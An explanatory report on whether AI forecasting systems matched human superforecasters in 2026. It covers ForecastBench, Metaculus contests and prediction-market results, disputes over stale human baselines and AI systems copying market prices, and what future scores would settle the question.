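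In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The benchmark combines dataset questions, drawn from regularly updated records such as share prices and economic statistics, with market questions, which come from forecasting platforms and often concern one-off events. The leading system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on market questions, the first time a named system had done so. Seventeen entries were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking for dataset questions.

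The institute cautioned that its superforecasters had last made forecasts in 2024, so they and the new systems had answered different questions. The comparison therefore relied on a statistical adjustment for the questions' difficulty, which becomes less reliable with time. The institute also noted that the margins of error overlapped. If Cassi's system were exactly as accurate as the superforecasters, luck alone would produce a result like this about 41% of the time. The institute concluded that the evidence favoured parity over an AI lead.

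In September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants. Forecasters on Metaculus had given a bot only a 15% chance of winning that season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. The winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, told reporters he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. But the Hindustan Times notes that the people who enter the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best, and that its questions cover only four months. Luck also matters a lot, because a Cup has only about fifty questions.

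Some AI forecasters have made money too. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, had gained 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio at the prediction market Kalshi. A developer at its rival Preseen had turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months. Alexander believes such stories but doesn't think they prove that AI forecasts better than the best people, who can probably beat these markets too. An AI can search hundreds of markets for mistakes in the time a person takes to study one. The Preseen developer told Alexander that he couldn't do it again because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. Traders who lose money also get less publicity.

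*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a more careful comparison. Metaculus put the same questions to ten of its professionals and to a team of the ten best bots. The score for a yes-or-no question is 100 times the natural logarithm of a ratio, the probability the bots gave to the actual outcome divided by the probability the professionals gave to it.

| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
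|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

In the spring of 2025, the bots typically gave the correct answer about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By the summer of 2026, the difference had shrunk to about a quarter of one percent, which is far too small to distinguish from luck. Individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

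### Old baselines and copied prices

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, disputes the ForecastBench result in *Not So Fast*. The company objects that the benchmark compares improving machines with a single set of human forecasts from July 2024. The superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, although experiments had shown that teams do better. Good Judgment also thinks the questions are unlike those its clients ask. One "market question" was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a system can tackle using climate data.

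These are fair objections to the claim of parity on ForecastBench. They apply less to the Metaculus series, in which professionals answer new questions each season and can discuss them. Good Judgment replies in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that Metaculus professionals aren't its Superforecasters, and that it has invited the leading AI companies to a proper contest but they haven't answered. Both Good Judgment and the companies that sell AI forecasts have a commercial interest, which is a reason to treat their claims with care.

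Another objection is that AI systems may be repeating market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the current price with each market question, and forecasts from one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system predicted US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market. The system's explanations showed that it had relied heavily on market-based figures. A forecaster that only copies the market can never do better than it, so matching the market this way would not show how accurate forecasts could get.

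Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, worked out what copying is worth. ForecastBench converts an adjusted Brier score B into an index,

100 × (1 − √B),

so that always saying 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August, someone who submitted every price unchanged would have scored 70.9 on market questions. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the prices and 68.1 with them, so they would have done better to copy. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none clearly beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

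Cassi's system, with 76.6, and the superforecasters, with 75.6, came closest. Judged alone, each beat the market by more than luck would easily explain, and judging them alone was reasonable because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters had seen the prices too. On the 57 of their questions that had been settled, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Copying the market prices therefore explains the scores of many weaker systems better than it explains Cassi's. These prices also seem to have fallen short of the best that people could predict.

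The Forecasting Research Institute announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

### What scores would settle the dispute

Both sides expected AI to reach the level of the best people. They disagree about what happens next, so parity in 2026 fits both views. Narayanan and Kapoor don't appear to have responded to the new results. They restated their general thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), before AI had caught up, and are turning it into a book for publication in 2027.

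Alexander estimated in July 2026 that AI systems were gaining about 0.9 points a month on his scale. At that rate, starting from a score of 30, they would pass the professionals early in 2027 and reach about 52 by the summer of 2028, above even the generous estimate for Samotsvety. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the scores should level off not far above 35. Alexander expects a good indication of which forecast is right within a year and a decisive one within two.

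That may be optimistic, because small leads are hard to detect. The summer result implies a standard error of about 3.2 points in the Metaculus comparison, so the true difference could easily have been six points in either direction. On questions where the market probability is 50%, Alexander's three ideal AIs would beat the market by about 4, 6 and 13 points on the same measure. Their leads would be smaller where the answer was already nearly certain. Even a 50% chance of clearly detecting a 4-point lead would take about three seasons, or a year. A 13-point lead would probably show up in one season.

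Scores could level off because of the models' shortcomings rather than a limit on what can be predicted. The best model in the Freeciv tests was still well short of the estimated limit, so a plateau there would have come from the models and their data. A plateau in real forecasting would be better evidence of a limit if very different systems all stopped at the same level and more computing power and practice no longer helped. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with Preseen and used to doubt AI forecasting, reports no such plateau yet. Forecasting agents still fail to open some web pages, misapply probability and miss connections that people make. Correcting these errors should raise their scores, though perhaps only a little.

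Many human forecasters now use AI for research, and one forecaster at the AI company Mantic treats the company's system as another colleague. If people adopt the AI's forecasts, the gap in accuracy between people and AI could stay near zero while both improve greatly. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed their human forecasters only "simple automated tools", so a fair test of their prediction needs some people who work without advanced AI. It also needs a fixed standard, such as a simple formula, because market prices will reflect the AI's forecasts too.

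Forecasters can also be compared by how far ahead they can predict. The psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. If AI could do as well several years ahead, people could not have been near the limit of what can be predicted. Nobody has had time to test this properly. Astral Codex Ten's *Suggest Questions For The 2027 ACX/Metaculus Prediction Contest* invites AI agents to enter a contest of about 35 questions whose answers will be known by the end of 2027, a longer period than a Metaculus Cup covers but still well short of several years.

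### Where knowledge seems to be the limit

An average score can hide large differences between subjects. Forecasters have done especially badly on AI progress. In a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, superforecasters gave the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while experts gave them 24.6%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions settled by mid-2025.

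The mistakes have continued. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a survey, published five months before the parity result, in which the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench standard by 2028 and the median expert by 2030. In the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten cites this forecast as an example of how these forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year.

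These cases are less independent than they look. Ten unrelated events that each have a 10% chance will all happen once in ten billion tries, but if all ten depend on whether one trend continues, they could all happen one time in ten. Some experts told Alexander that the whole series might be a single piece of bad luck of this kind. The figures from the 2022 tournament also leave out advances that people expected but that didn't happen.

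Still, some people made much better forecasts from facts that were already public. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a set of predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo's technical forecasts mostly held up, including that chatbots would write notes to themselves and then become agents. Nardo attributes such success partly to taking steady trends seriously even when they pointed to strange outcomes. Most superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened before, which works badly when there is little precedent. Much of their error about AI therefore seems to have come from using the wrong theory.

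Kokotajlo's political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Politics may be less settled in advance, or it may lack a trend as simple as the one in AI. We can't tell from his record which explanation is right.

AI forecasters are also weak at conditional questions, such as how a change of government would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. In November 2026, experts at the institute thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions.
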